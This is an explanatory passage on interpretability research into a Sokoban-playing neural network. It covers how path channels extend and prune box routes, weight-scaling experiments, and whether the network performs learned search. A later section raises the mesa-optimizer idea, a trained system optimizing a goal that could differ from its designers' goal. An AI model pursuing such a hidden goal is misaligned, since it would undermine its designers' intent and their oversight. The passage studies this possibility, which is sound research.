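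A rough calculation shows why such a small change can matter so much. Suppose each extra square in a route keeps 80% of the activation, and the activation has no effect once it falls below 5% of its original strength. The route then fades out after 13 squares, since $0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the share kept to 96%, and the route can reach 73 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activation grows with each square.

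A factor of 1.4 was too strong for the real network. The plan got stuck in a loop, the network could no longer backtrack, and activations on other squares changed chaotically. This failure fits the account of backtracking, because a route that supports itself too strongly will not give way to a negative signal from one end. The main text of the conference version gives 1.4 as the factor that worked, but its appendix uses 1.2 and shows 1.4 failing.

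Strengthening only the kernels of the path channels did not work as well as strengthening all the weights that update the hidden state. If the path channels extended routes entirely by themselves, the two changes should have had similar effects, so other channels probably help. Some of them may be among the 21 that nobody can label.

The researchers also followed the competition between directions through training. They measured it by

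$$\frac{\text{self}-\text{cross}}{|\text{self}|+|\text{cross}|},$$

where "self" is the average weight from a direction to itself and "cross" is the average weight between different directions. This score rose from −1 to +1 between about 10 and 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the way through. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a rapid phase transition. But the score is exactly +1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, however small they are, so it would jump even if both weights crossed zero slowly. The weights continued to grow long afterwards. The early date is still informative, since the agent already benefited strongly from thinking steps after 70 million steps of training.

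### What the circuit explains about pauses and edits

More ticks give longer plans because each pass through a layer can extend a route by only one square. The network holds copies of the plan in all three layers, so a route can grow by several squares per step. On the 20×20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw routes extend seven to ten squares from both the box and the target within the first four steps. This is about two squares per step at each end, well below the nine the architecture allows. The mark on a new square probably needs more than one pass to become strong enough to extend the route further.

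The corridor test gave a somewhat faster rate in Bush's agent, about four squares per thinking step. The two agents may differ, and one test followed a walking route while the other followed box routes. Still, at either rate, a long route takes several thinking steps to complete. The same reasoning would explain why DRC(1,1), which makes one pass through one layer per step, plans only a short way ahead.

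More thinking time eventually stops helping because the signal fades with distance. If a signal dies out after 15 squares, running the network longer will not carry it to the sixteenth. On the largest zig-zag levels, the agent failed no matter how many thinking steps it had.

The circuit may also explain why a pause sometimes makes the agent play worse. The first route to connect a box to a target gets stronger and suppresses the others, so if a bad route connects during the pause, the network may keep it. The experiment with two hand-drawn routes, in which the network kept the longer one, supports this, as do the two levels in which Bush's agent ignored a shortcut after completing a longer route.

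The extension kernels spread activation from an edited arrow, as from any other, to the squares ahead of and behind it, so a single arrow can grow into a new route. But the rest of the old route keeps activating the old direction, which wins the competition if the edit is too weak or ends too soon. This would explain why Taufeeque's team had to suppress the conflicting directions when they edited a move, and why Bush's team got better results when they also blocked the short route.

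These explanations have different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Proposed link | Direct test | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels store the plan from step to step | erasing their memory | that nothing else stored in them matters |
| Directions compete at a square | cutting the weights between them in one level | how often this decides a route in ordinary levels |
| Negative activation shortens blocked routes | changing its sign | that removing it would be enough |
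| Fading limits the length of a plan | strengthening the hidden-state weights | how much of the effect comes from the extension kernels |
| Thinking time helps by lengthening routes | routes grow during a pause | that this growth causes the higher success rate |
| Extension and competition decide whether an edit lasts | edits sometimes spread and sometimes vanish | that these kernels are the reason |

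### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering, and they list several behaviours that it doesn't explain:

- The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then comes back to the first, which saves walking. The researchers don't know how the network decides when to switch.
- Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the network chooses, for no apparent reason.
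- Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart.
- The role of the unlabelled channels is unclear. An appendix describes them as not very useful, while the main text of the June 2025 version says that they are sometimes important and seem to matter more on difficult levels.

When to switch boxes is an important question because finding a route for a single box is easy, and Sokoban is hard mostly because boxes get in each other's way. In a Cutoff level, the near box is one clear push from the entrance target, but Bush's agent drops this route after a few thinking steps because the push would shut the agent out of the corridor. Negative signals from walls and competition between directions don't seem to explain this. The route meets no wall, so nothing sends a negative signal back along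 it, and it is the shortest route and the first to connect, so it should win any competition.

The circuit described so far would make that fatal push. Some other mechanism must prevent it by counting the agent's planned path, or the needs of another box, against an open route. The heuristics that prevent deadlocks may do this, but nobody has traced them in the weights. The strongest evidence of planning therefore comes from a part of the network that is less well understood.

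### How the researchers' view of search changed

Bush and colleagues reported a "strong resemblance to parallelized bidirectional search" in their agent, based on decoded plans that grew from both ends. Their co-author Adrià Garriga-Alonso also worked on the FAR.AI papers, whose claims about search changed more than once.

In the revised version of their 2024 paper, public by the end of May 2025, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues reported with low confidence a lack of explicit search. A month later, the FAR.AI team put "learned search" in the title of its reverse-engineering paper. In that paper, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that the network performs bidirectional search, as Bush and colleagues had argued, and that its path-channel activations are analogous to a value function.

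They also presented the network as the first clear example of an agentic mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer, a term from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is a system produced by training that itself optimizes for a goal. That goal could differ from the one its designers trained it on. Whether the Sokoban network is an example depends largely on whether it searches.

Taufeeque and colleagues are more cautious in the abstract of the conference version. They describe a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm" and only part of a transition model, and do not mention a value function. But in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for their conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues credit the network with "sort of a value function" and still call it a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

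The team moved from "no explicit search" to "learned search" because it had found the extension kernels and the competition between directions. The later change looks more like a choice of words. The circuit stayed much the same, but the team became less willing to name its parts after textbook components.

### Does it meet the definition?

The FAR.AI team's definition of search requires generating plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. The plans may be partial, and the network clearly generates such plans. In the level with two equally good routes, it represents both within two ticks. It also selects, because competition between directions leaves only one active on the box's square, but it is harder to establish whether the network evaluates the plans.

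Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network evaluates routes because its activations do the job of a value function, which tells a search algorithm which plan to keep. A strong activation helps a route survive, and a negative activation from an obstacle spreads back along the route and removes it. They acknowledge that a route's value is spread across its squares rather than stored as a single number. Each square has its own activation, the squares influence each other in both directions, and the route's strength depends on the values they settle to.

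Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had looked for such values in a different way, using linear probes that predict the network's value output. Probes that read a single square explained 41.0% to 79.2% of the variance, much less than probes that read the whole board. If the network scored alternative routes, the single-square probes might give different values along each one. The researchers looked for this pattern and did not find it.

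This is weak evidence against search. The probes learned from the value output, which gives one number per position for the agent's overall prospects, and never from the value of a route that the agent rejected. A network could rank routes by some other quantity, such as the strength of its path channels, and these probes wouldn't detect this. The team also tried a probe for "possible" box directions, which might have picked up rejected alternatives. It reached about 30% accuracy, but the paper reports this in an unfinished sentence and doesn't define the label.

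The hand-drawn routes are a better test of what the activations measure. The network kept the 13-square route over the 7-square one because the longer route had the stronger activation, though it was clearly worse for the agent's reward. If that push finished the level, the six extra moves would lower the discounted value of the final bonus from $10 \times 0.97^7 \approx 8.1$ to $10 \times 0.97^{13} \approx 6.7$, and each extra move would also carry a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the activations don't account for a plan's length. The network normally picks short routes only because they connect sooner.

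The activations record how well a route is connected and whether something blocks it, but they don't estimate the reward it would bring. Whether this counts as evaluation depends on how strictly one reads the definition. A definition that excludes the network for lacking a value function would probably also exclude breadth-first search, which computer scientists call search even though it assigns no values to routes. Breadth-first search expands outwards one step at a time and stops at the first complete route, and for a single box the network does something similar from both ends at once.

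But breadth-first search keeps an exact record of the positions it has reached, each including the agent and every box, while the network has only marks on squares. The network treats each box separately, and Taufeeque and colleagues found no single representation of a future board. It can hold two routes for one box at once, but nobody has found it holding and comparing two complete solutions to a level, each with its own order of pushes. Even for one box, it compares directions on individual squares, and the comparison can end before both routes are finished.

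The network can reasonably be read as running a limited search for each box's route, if the first connected route counts as the best one. There is no good evidence yet that it searches over solutions to the whole level. On this reading, the 2024 finding and the 2025 title contradict each other less than they seem to, because the finding concerned rival plans with values attached, while the title was based on how routes grow and disappear.

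Testing the claim about whole levels would require routes that differ in their consequences but not in their connections. An experimenter could give a box two open routes of equal length, one of which would later trap a second box, and start the network with both routes already complete and equally strong. Removing the second box and its target would provide a control. If the harmful route lost activation only when the second box was present, the path channels would reflect more than whether a route is open. Making the trap occur later, while keeping the board near the first box the same, would then show how far ahead consequences affect the network's plan.
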